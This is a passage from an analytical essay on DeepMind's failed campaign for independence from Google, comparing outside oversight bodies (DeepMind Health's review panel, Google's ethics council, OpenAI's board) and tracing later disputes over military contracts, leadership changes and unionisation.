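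In the conversation with Hoffman a year later, Suleyman said, "I really screwed up," and described himself as "very demanding, and pretty relentless". He said his unreasonable expectations had created "a very rough environment for some people". He had been working with a coach for several years, and the coach had recently interviewed people who used to report to him at DeepMind.

This apology is fuller than most executives give, but narrower than the allegations. Suleyman spoke of complaints by "a couple of colleagues" in about 2017 and 2018, while Insider described a pattern that lasted for years. He admitted to being harsh and unreasonable, but did not call his behaviour bullying in either statement. Hoffman was unlikely to press him on the difference, since he was an old friend who was welcoming Suleyman to his firm.

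### A vice president with no staff

Suleyman did not return to DeepMind. On 5 December 2019 he announced that he would join Kent Walker, Jeff Dean and others at Google to work on the opportunities and effects of applied AI. Hassabis wrote in a blog post that Suleyman had helped to "set us up for long-term success". In the same post, quoted in BusinessLive's *Deepmind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set for role at Google*, Hassabis said that DeepMind had spent the past year "formalising a leadership team" for its second decade.

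Suleyman became a vice president at Google, with only two layers of management between him and Pichai. Tech Brew called the move a promotion, but he lost his division. Google and DeepMind described the new job as an "individual contributor role", a corporate term for a job with no people to manage.

Google reportedly thought Suleyman's conduct was a grey area, which would explain why it kept him but gave him no staff. The company may also have preferred to keep a famous founder who knew a lot about its AI plans. Tech Brew contrasted Google's tolerance of Suleyman with its swift dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its AI ethics team, whose research had challenged the company's direction on language models.

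### Conduct or convenience

There is strong evidence that Suleyman lost his job because of how he treated people. Google and DeepMind both confirmed that an outside lawyer had investigated him and that he had stopped managing large teams as a result. He has apologised at least twice, without suggesting that the complaints were invented or politically motivated.

Some of his colleagues may still have found the complaints convenient. By 2019 the campaign had taken up years of their time without result. If the complaints went back years, DeepMind could have acted earlier, when Suleyman still had his health team and the deal was still possible. Olson's column gives this suspicion some support. Matt Whaley, a union officer who had advised DeepMind employees on bullying, told her that these employees were unusually afraid to raise concerns and felt that "management would be backed up no matter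 what". DeepMind declined to comment. If Whaley was right, it is fair to wonder why the company stopped protecting Suleyman when it did.

The delay could also have more ordinary explanations. Frightened employees often complain late, and an investigation takes months. Once an outside lawyer had put findings in writing, DeepMind would have run a serious legal risk by leaving Suleyman in charge.

It is also hard to say who would have plotted against him. Hassabis wanted independence too, and was still involved in the talks when they ended in 2021. Google's executives had more to gain from silencing him. Companies do sometimes quiet critics by hiring them, but giving him a job within two levels of the chief executive would have been an odd way to do it. No published account identifies anyone who encouraged the complaints or used them to stop the campaign.

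The complaints are therefore enough to explain his removal. Weariness with the campaign for autonomy may have affected how hard his colleagues tried to keep him, and perhaps when he was removed. The best test would be to compare his case with those of other senior DeepMind managers who faced similar complaints, but the company keeps such cases confidential.

### The effect on the talks

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the claim that Suleyman's removal cost DeepMind its independence.

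| Date | Suleyman | The talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018 | The period to which he dates the complaints | Retreat in Scotland, then the $15 billion term sheet on Mallaby's dating |
| After April 2018 | Still head of Applied | The deal collapses |
| November 2018 | Loses the health team to Google | No known offers |
| July or August 2019 | Goes on leave | No known offers |
| December 2019 | Announces his move to Google | Pichai replaces Page at Alphabet |
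| April 2021 | Vice president at Google | DeepMind tells staff that the talks are over |

The deal collapsed in 2018, before the lawyer investigated Suleyman and more than a year before he went on leave. But by his own account, the complaints date from when the deal was still being negotiated, so Google's executives could have heard about them and trusted him less. If Mallaby's dating is right, though, Google still signed the 2018 term sheet, so any such doubts did not stop the talks at that point.

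His removal may have done more damage in the quiet years that followed. Suleyman had been DeepMind's keenest campaigner for independence, had led its ethics work and had headed the division that was supposed to help pay for independence. He was probably also its best connection to Hoffman, who wrote that he had known Suleyman for more than a decade and described "a deep and lasting friendship". Once Suleyman was working at Google, a walkout that depended on Hoffman's money became even less likely.

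The talks continued, at least formally, for about twenty months after Suleyman went on leave. Hassabis had himself negotiated the 2016 terms with Page and could continue without Suleyman. Alphabet also formed DeepMind's guarantee company nine days after Bloomberg reported the leave. If that company was connected to the founders' plan, work on the plan may have continued without him.

Suleyman's importance is hard to measure because Page handed Alphabet to Pichai in the same week that Suleyman announced his move. DeepMind lost its most determined campaigner and its most sympathetic listener almost together. Page's departure probably mattered much more because, unlike Suleyman, he had the power to agree to a deal.

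If Suleyman had kept his job, he might have pushed for something smaller but still valuable once the main plan had failed, such as a version of the 2014 agreement that outsiders could enforce. But Pichai objected to losing Google's AI scientists, and it seems unlikely that Suleyman could have changed his mind in 2020. Suleyman's removal probably made the campaign end more quietly, and perhaps sooner, without changing the result.

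### After Google

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 to become a venture partner at Greylock, Hoffman's investment firm. Bloomberg's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock* (2022) described his time at the company as turbulent. He then co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, and Hoffman was among the investors who put $1.3 billion into it in 2023.

Hoffman eventually helped fund an independent laboratory under Suleyman, Inflection, but Suleyman did not stay long. In March 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and almost all of Inflection's staff followed him, according to TIME. Microsoft also agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for access to its models.

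In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. A reorganisation in March 2026 narrowed his job. GeekWire reported that another executive took over the Copilot assistant while Suleyman concentrated on advanced models and superintelligence. He was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November 2026, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported his warning that AI able to improve AI was dangerous.

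## Whether an independent board would have held

The founders' 3-3-3 board and trustees never met, so nobody knows what would have happened the first time they said no to Google. Three bodies that did exist give some idea: the panel Suleyman set up to review DeepMind's health work, Google's short-lived ethics council for AI, and the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI.

| | DeepMind Health's review panel | Google's ethics council | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
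|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Suleyman | Google | The existing directors |
| What they could decide | What to investigate and publish | Nothing, only advise | Anything, including who ran the company |
| Who could close the body | DeepMind and its owner | Google | No owner or investor |
| What happened | Google took over the health team and the panel closed | Google ended it after staff objected to a member | The directors dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days |

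### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The Independent Review Panel began work in 2016. Its nine members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, whom the others elected as chair. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote that Suleyman had picked the members himself and that they worked unpaid. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 and agreed to increase it when they spent £59,315. They could hire any expert without DeepMind's approval and talk freely to the press. They were only obliged to publish a report each year.

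Few companies give outsiders this much freedom. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should copy the arrangement. But the reviewers had no power to stop a project, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed when one of them asked for the powers of a non-executive director.

New rules in 2018 gave DeepMind slightly more control. Each reviewer could now receive £6,157 a year. The panel would give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which was reasonable because it only gave DeepMind time to reply. The panel's chair and someone from DeepMind would nominate new reviewers together, but Suleyman, the head of Applied, would make the final decision. This rule was worse, because it let him reject anyone he did not want reviewing his own division.

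In June 2018, around the time the $15 billion deal was failing, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to break a promise. It urged the company to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. The founders were privately asking Google for something very similar.

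In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), Dominic King, who led the health team, thanked the reviewers for holding the company to account. He promised to work on its business model, its contracts with hospitals and the diversity of the patients it consulted, but did not say how DeepMind would protect these promises from Alphabet. He probably had no good answer, since the manager of a subsidiary cannot bind its parent.

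Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the health team would join Google, but did not mention the panel. DeepMind confirmed in September 2019 that the team had moved. A spokesperson told the Financial Times (reprinted by BIIA as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*) that the panel had been designed for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global one. The Wall Street Journal also reported persistent disagreements about the panel's effectiveness (on Flipboard as *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*).

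Google had an ordinary business reason to combine its health projects, and may not have closed the panel to silence it. Once the projects were combined, there was no DeepMind Health left to review. This is more worrying than an open quarrel would have been, because it means an owner can remove an overseer without rejecting its advice. Phil Booth of the privacy group medConfidential made a similar point about patient data in IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. He said staff had promised not to give the data to Google, so DeepMind's owners handed over the whole team, "data included".

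The hospitals were in a stronger position than the panel because they had contracts that limited what DeepMind could do with patient data. DeepMind said it needed their consent to transfer those contracts to Google. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, told the Financial Times that DeepMind's wider promise never to connect the data with Google was "meaningless without a contractual back-up". The panel could report a broken promise, but a hospital could refuse to sign a new contract or go to court.

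### Brin's complaint about outsiders

In Mallaby's account, Sergey Brin objected to outside reviewers because he thought they served their own reputations. Mallaby sympathizes, and thinks the health panel's criticism of DeepMind showed distorted incentives. The worry is reasonable in principle. Reviewers get little credit for approving an app that works but a lot of blame for approving one that leaks medical records. They also aren't the ones harmed if they delay something useful, so objecting is often safer for them.

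But the 2018 report does not read like an attempt to win attention by attacking DeepMind. Some of its eight formal recommendations are very modest. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to relaunch its website sooner, for example, and to stop paying its patient advisers in shopping vouchers, which put the poorest at a disadvantage. They also gave a good deal of praise. They agreed with their own outside expert that DeepMind's work with the public put it in a "leadership position" in its field, and they saw no need for another security audit that year. They warned that people would suspect a hidden profit motive if DeepMind kept quiet about its business model, but said they did not believe there was one.

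The newspapers made the report sound harsher than it was. According to the article that BIIA reprinted, the reviewers were concerned that DeepMind might use its access to data to "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet. In the report itself, the reviewers did warn against locking hospitals into DeepMind's systems, but they also said they were encouraged by the company's use of open technical standards. An executive in California who saw mainly the headlines could easily have concluded that the reviewers were showing off.

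The privacy group medConfidential had the opposite complaint. Its *Initial comment on the Google DeepMind Independent Reviewers report* compared DeepMind's use of the first report to a suspect's use of his mother as an alibi. The group thought the reviewers had treated the lack of a safe way to test the app as a problem for everyone, when suitable methods existed and DeepMind had not used them.

Huppert also passed up a good chance to build a reputation as a critic. He had already finished his term as chair when DeepMind announced that the health team would join Google, and experts condemned the move as a breach of trust. But he told the Financial Times that he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously.

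Mallaby may know of private behaviour by the reviewers that supports his judgement, but the published report does not support it. Finding fault was also their job. Suleyman wrote in the panel's first report that he had wanted people "who could be angry and critical", and the reviewers wrote that they would deserve no public trust if they became "uncritical cheerleaders". After the Royal Free ruling, a favourable report would have been worth very little if the public had thought the reviewers could not criticise DeepMind.

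Brin's complaint is more convincing as a warning about the trustees. They would have been much more famous than the health reviewers, and with real powers they could have delayed a good product to protect their own reputations. Majority voting would have limited this danger, since one trustee could not have blocked a project alone. But the insiders' incentives were hardly better, since Alphabet's three directors would have had a financial interest in the company and the founders would have been judging their own work. The 3-3-3 design was a sensible response to these distorted incentives because it put people with different ones on the same board.

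### Google's nine-day council

Google tried its own outside ethics body in March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members who would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition. They included an economist, a philosopher, a drone entrepreneur and William Burns, a former American diplomat. In the founding document, Google (2019) asked the council to consider "complex challenges" and offer perspectives, but gave it no decisions to make.

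Employees objected to one member of the council, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. Nearly 2,500 signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it before it had met.

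The council never disagreed with Google's management, so it is weak evidence of how Google would have treated a real veto. Kelsey Piper of Vox called membership an "unpaid, toothless position", as quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*. But Joanna Bryson, one of the members, said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that she did not think Google had appointed them "just to have a poster on a wall", and that companies needed to show they had tried to build their products properly. Both could be right, since Google may well have wanted good advice without wanting anyone to be able to enforce it.

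Some experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review made criticisms that also apply to DeepMind's plan. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, said the members looked like a list of important people Google knew, with only one philosopher. DeepMind's founders took the same approach when they asked Barack Obama to be a trustee. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought four meetings a year were too few to change the direction of research, and six busy trustees would probably have had the same problem.

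Piper thought that a better board would publish specific recommendations and that Google should have to say whether it had followed them and why. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted her proposal when reporting the closure. DeepMind's health panel already worked in a similar way, and its second report printed the company's replies to concerns raised in the first. This did some good, as DeepMind fixed or planned to fix small security flaws, changed how its app handled alerts and consulted patients much more. DeepMind's managers were free to make all these changes themselves, but not to carry out the recommendation about Alphabet.

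Google's employees had no formal authority over the council, but they got it shut down in just over a week. Management had good reason to listen because it needed them to stay. Four years later, the same kind of staff pressure defeated OpenAI's board, even though that board had full formal authority.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit company, which the nonprofit controlled, to raise money for computers and staff. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense. This was the closest existing arrangement to what DeepMind's founders had wanted. Olson told Tech Policy Press that the "gravitational pull" of the big technology companies had drawn in both laboratories.

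On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had a clear legal right to dismiss him. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed it too. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

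OpenAI's directors gave way because they could dismiss a chief executive but could not make the staff work for his replacement. No court or investor overruled them. Microsoft could afford to pay the staff, and it had the computers they used and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but the research would have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

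The directors could have accepted that outcome. The New York Times reported that one of them, Helen Toner, had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. She had a point, because a nonprofit meant to make AGI safe has no duty to preserve a particular company. But a collapse would have made sense on safety grounds only if it slowed dangerous work or moved it to a safer organization, and most of the staff moving to Microsoft would have done neither.

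OpenAI's board had also made mistakes. Three directors, including Reid Hoffman, had left earlier that year, and the others had not replaced them. After dismissing Altman, the board gave staff almost no explanation, so they had little reason to take its side. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A larger board that had explained itself might have lasted longer.

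In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers over charities. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

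The foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper this is a stronger safety veto than anything reported in DeepMind's plan. But when the new structure began, every foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. To overrule the company, most of the foundation's directors would therefore have to reverse a decision they had helped make.

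The two attorneys general had an advantage over the 2023 board because they did not need OpenAI's staff to work for them and could have gone to court to block the restructuring. They got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, though they did not stop it from becoming a more ordinary company. DeepMind would have had a similar outside enforcer only if it had become a charity.

### What DeepMind's plan would have changed

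A defender of the founders' plan could fairly say that none of these bodies properly tested it. The health panel and the ethics council could only advise, and OpenAI's directors handled their one big decision badly. DeepMind's board would have had a vote on how the laboratory was run, a large guaranteed budget and trustees who published their decisions.

The binding vote would have solved the health panel's main problem. Google could not have taken over the health team if the founders and two of the independent directors had voted against it, assuming Alphabet could not dismiss the board. But OpenAI's directors also had a binding vote, and it did not help them once the staff were ready to leave.

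Ten years of funding would have protected the board from budget cuts, but it would not have kept researchers at DeepMind. Google had its own AI laboratory, more computers than anyone could promise DeepMind, and shares to offer new recruits. A contract term barring Google from hiring DeepMind's staff would have helped, but competition law limits such agreements, and no account of the talks mentions such a term.

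The company's legal form might have helped a little, because in a company limited by guarantee, DeepMind's researchers would not have been waiting to sell shares whose price depended on one man keeping his job.

Publishing the trustees' decisions would have helped mainly before a crisis. If the trustees had explained their reasoning for years, researchers would have had some basis for trusting them in a dispute. OpenAI's staff had no such basis for trusting their board. But the health panel published its findings, and Google still took over the team. Publication helps only if readers can act on the decision, such as a hospital with a contract or a few hundred researchers willing to resign.

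The board's chances would have depended a lot on whom it was opposing. If Google had wanted DeepMind to build something for the military, and both Hassabis and the independent directors had refused, the board would have had a very good chance of prevailing. Most researchers would probably have supported Hassabis, so Google would have had to back down or lose many of them.

Suppose the trustees had wanted to stop work as DeepMind neared AGI, and Hassabis had decided to carry on. He could have taken a job at Google and invited his staff to join him, much as Altman could have done at Microsoft, and Google would gladly have hired them. The trustees would have kept DeepMind's name, its remaining budget and perhaps its code, but the research would have continued under Google's control. The plan therefore offered much better protection against Google than against DeepMind's own leaders.

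The researchers might not have been united either. If DeepMind had been independent when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some would surely have wanted to release a rival quickly and others to wait. A board that voted to wait would have needed the impatient researchers to stay, but Google Brain was working on the same problem and had good reason to hire them.

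## Whether influence inside Google replaced the missing board

After the talks ended in April 2021, Hassabis stayed at Google and changed his mind about how to make AI safe. He later spoke of redirecting the energy from the "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust". Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, quoted this remark in 2026, along with Hassabis's statement that "Safety isn't about governance structures." If Hassabis is right, DeepMind lost little when Google turned down the board, because he could do the board's work by winning the trust of Google's leaders.

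### The case for trust

A trustless arrangement holds even when each side expects the other to cheat. It is hard to write because the lawyers have to foresee every way Google might get round the contract, and each gap they close gives Google another reason not to sign. Two executives who trust each other can sometimes settle a question in an afternoon, but DeepMind's founders worked on a trustless arrangement for years with expensive advisers and never got beyond a term sheet.

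Hassabis also came to think that limits set years in advance end up in the wrong place. For example, the 2014 agreement by Hodson's account covered only AGI, as if AGI would arrive on a particular day and everyone would recognise it. Instead, language models improved gradually, and Google put them into its products along the way. A panel with authority only over AGI would have had no say in many of the important decisions Google made in the meantime. The ban on military work has turned out to be too broad. Taken literally, it would stop DeepMind from helping an army protect its hospitals from hackers, work that few supporters of the ban would have opposed.

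Someone who takes part in Google's decisions can respond to each case as it arises, and can influence products that an independent DeepMind would never have worked on.

Suleyman also came to call the talks futile, but he could believe Google was never going to sign and still think a board would have been worth having. Both men went on to run AI for very large companies, so they had little incentive to conclude that such companies can't be trusted with it.

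Olson draws the opposite lesson in *Supremacy*. In her account, Hassabis and Altman both set out to build AGI for everyone's benefit, but needed money and computers on a scale only the largest technology companies could supply, and their safeguards eventually gave way to the interests of Google and Microsoft. If she is right, an insider keeps his influence only while his goals roughly match the company's.

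It is hard to choose between these views from ordinary decisions, because Hassabis and Google agreed about most things. Cases where Google stood to gain from something the founders had once ruled out are more useful. Military work is the clearest case, since a ban on it was one of the founders' two conditions for the sale.

### The review body and the merger

In 2021, DeepMind got an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives instead of a board of its own. Google also planned to enlarge its team of AI ethics researchers, according to Singh.

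The executives on the board all ultimately worked for Pichai. Such a board can still be useful, because senior executives know what Google is planning and a product manager will probably listen to a vice president sooner than to a professor. They could well have stopped a careless product, but they lacked the power to stop something Pichai wanted. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, proposed a new review body during the 2026 dispute over military work, which suggests that he did not think the existing one was adequate.

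The merger with Google Brain in April 2023 is much better evidence for Hassabis's view. Two years after failing to get DeepMind a board of its own, he became chief executive of the combined laboratory, which put him in charge of what had been DeepMind's main rival inside Google. No version of the founders' plan would have given him that authority. If an independent DeepMind had delayed a risky system, Google Brain could have carried on without it. After the merger, Hassabis could at least in principle have slowed the work of both.

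He also got much of what he had hoped for from independence. Google paid for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and, Axios noted, helped him and his colleague John Jumper win a Nobel prize in 2024. He also led Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet spin-off that uses AI to discover drugs. But Google had no reason to object to a Nobel prize or a drug company, so these successes don't show what would happen when it did object.

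The merger gave Hassabis influence over Google's AI, but it also ended DeepMind's separation from Google and any realistic prospect of his taking DeepMind out of the company. DeepMind's researchers now worked with Brain's on the Gemini models behind Google's main AI products, so a spin-out would have taken Google's most important models with it. Before 2023, Google could have let DeepMind go and still kept an AI laboratory of its own.

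### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google promised in its AI Principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a separate pledge that year to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

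Google removed its own promise in February 2025. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that many engineers were angry because they thought the company was going back on its ethical assurances.

Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that announced the change. He has since maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true of someone who had helped announce the removal of a weapons ban.

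Hassabis has a reasonable defence. He and his co-author, the Google executive James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Many people who opposed military AI in 2014 had come to accept something like this by 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine. If Hassabis had too, he was following his own advice to revise a limit when the facts change.

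But nobody outside Google can tell whether Hassabis persuaded his colleagues, they persuaded him, or he lost the argument and put his name to the result, because influence exercised in private leaves very little evidence. The founders' trustees would have published their decisions, so the public would at least have known whether they approved of dropping the ban.

### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The department's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and few people outside the department will learn how it uses Gemini there. Nolan reported that Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said the decision made him "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the laboratory.

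Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal by persuading powerful people inside the company, the method Hassabis favours. By his own account, more than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to fight it. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival laboratory in a similar dispute with the Pentagon, but did not champion Turner's idea that he should head a review body. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. They did nothing with it before Google signed the deal.

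More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider the agreement because of the risks of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google kept it, and Turner resigned in June.

The employee protest against Project Maven in 2018 was more successful, but far more employees joined it, and Nolan found that many barely noticed the 2026 deal. Google may also have thought it risked less this time, since several competitors were making the same choice and researchers who objected on principle had fewer other places to work.

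Kirsch called the contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust. One case can't show that Hassabis had no influence, because he or his safety staff may have changed many decisions about Gemini that outsiders never heard about. But it is a fair test, given the conditions of the sale.

It is less clear what outcome Hassabis wanted. If he opposed the agreement and Pichai overruled him, his influence inside Google was not enough to stop it. If he supported it, anyone who relied on the 2014 promise had been depending on him not to change his mind. An independent board was supposed to guard against both possibilities.

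### Hassabis steps aside

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. Google made him a senior vice president reporting to Pichai but did not give him the title of chief executive.

In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as one that Hassabis wanted. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He said he would keep working with Pichai on global questions about AGI and would advise Kavukcuoglu, who now oversees the development of Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app.

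In most companies a chairman leads the board that can dismiss the chief executive, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board for Hassabis to chair. He may still have a lot of influence, since Pichai evidently values his advice and few people know more about AI, but he can no longer order the people building Gemini to wait.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it "a small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many colleagues were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

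A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The denial may be accurate, since Kavukcuoglu is an insider who has been at DeepMind for more than thirteen years and started its deep learning team. He also told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", according to Axios. But Google grants that autonomy and could withdraw it in another reorganisation.

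Google had commercial reasons for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, was still unreleased in August, and engineers told Nolan that the company had been slow to make its models good at writing code. They also complained that Hassabis was seldom seen around the Gemini teams, whereas Sergey Brin had come out of retirement and was working closely with them. Google replied that Hassabis was present and often in the London office. If the engineers are right, Hassabis had been losing influence because he spent less time with the teams than Brin, who also controls a large share of Alphabet's votes.

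The founders had wanted a board to guard against this kind of change. Hassabis and Pichai took years to build trust, and Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, will have to earn that trust himself.

Dean left Google on the same day. His new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation. Axios reported that he told the New York Times the company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", and that this was easier outside a public company. Dean had been about as senior as a scientist at Google could be, so one of the people best placed to influence Google from within also saw some value in a different legal structure. Discovery Loop will still depend partly on Google, which will supply it with money and cloud computing.

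### The union drive in London

DeepMind's London staff began their own attempt to limit Google after the company dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. The Pentagon agreement made the effort public. In May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of the laboratory's British employees. Nolan called this the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory.

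The unions said employees had organised a vote before they sent the request. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize" at that stage, presumably meaning an official ballot of the whole workforce. According to *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026), Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service. If those talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can compel an employer to recognise a union.

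The ballot had still not taken place at the start of December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected it soon but gave no date. About 1,200 people work in the London office, and the unions would win with a majority of those who vote.

The organisers want employees to have the right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, including technology that would let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. This would be a much smaller power than the founders sought, because Google could give a military project that staff refused to a team in California. But if hundreds of researchers refused together, Google would find them hard to replace. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, wrote that DeepMind worried so much about losing people that it had avoided layoffs for years.

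DeepMind argues that the union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Its legal argument is fairly strong, because a British employer that has to recognise a union through the official procedure must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. A victory in the ballot would therefore give the staff a negotiator and more publicity, but no veto over military work.

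Some employees have lost patience with persuasion. Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for electricity grids, began to question her job when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She had taken part in the union campaign before she left.

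Liguori also published the contract DeepMind gives its researchers, which contained a clause barring them for life from sharing negative opinions about the laboratory. She told Steinhorn she had found nothing so restrictive at any other frontier laboratory, and that "criticism is not disparagement". Steinhorn wrote that the company was considering changing the clause, including for people who had already signed. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, found that frustration with such restrictions was growing among London employees in November.

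The clause matters to Hassabis's argument because, if safety depends on trust inside the company, outsiders need a way to learn from its employees whether that trust is justified. A company may reasonably stop employees from publishing its code or plans. But if it also forbids them to criticise it for life, the public has little reason to take their silence as evidence that the trust is justified.

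Google did make one concession to unions that autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that the company would let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross. A new law had given unions the right to enter workplaces, so the recruiters did not depend on Google's goodwill.

### Whether independence would have changed the result

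OpenAI has no parent company, yet it signed a similar agreement with the Pentagon for classified use, so independence from a larger company was not enough to make a laboratory refuse such a deal. Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also signed similar agreements.

Anthropic, which also has no parent company, did refuse to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Anthropic had not objected to military work in general, and the military already used its products, so its limits were much narrower than the ban DeepMind's founders obtained in 2014. This fits Hassabis's point about badly placed lines, because a company that had rejected all military work could not have argued about these two uses in particular, and might have found it harder to hold its position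 as the politics of defence changed.

Still, Anthropic's leaders could refuse because no owner could overrule them, whereas Pichai could have signed however strongly Hassabis objected. Independence gives a laboratory's leaders the power to refuse, but they must also be willing to use it and able to withstand the consequences.

An independent DeepMind would have found those consequences hard to bear, because it would still have depended on Google for money. If DeepMind had refused the Pentagon and received the same designation as Anthropic, Google would have had to worry about relying on DeepMind's work in anything it sold to the military, and so would have had a strong reason to press DeepMind to give in. Anthropic had many customers and investors, so no single company could apply that much pressure.

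The 3-3-3 board might have approved the agreement anyway, especially if Hassabis had supported it, since Alphabet would then have needed only one independent member's vote. The board would have made it possible to refuse the agreement, which Google's ownership did not, but opponents would still have had to win the vote.

Google could also have served the Pentagon without DeepMind, by selling it Google Brain's language models. DeepMind's researchers would then have avoided work they thought was wrong, which would have mattered a great deal to people like Turner and Liguori. But the military would probably still have had capable models from Google, OpenAI and others.

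Researchers who left Google for Anthropic include John Jumper, who went in June, and two other scientists known for their work on AlphaFold. The employees who spoke to Nolan explained the departures mainly by generous offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Ethics may have influenced some of the researchers, as it did Turner, but there isn't much evidence that ethical objections to Google's choice drove the larger exodus.

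### Hassabis's plan for a public watchdog

In July 2026, the month before he stepped aside, Hassabis proposed a new outside body to oversee advanced AI. He set out the plan in an essay, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", and discussed it in an interview for the Axios article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

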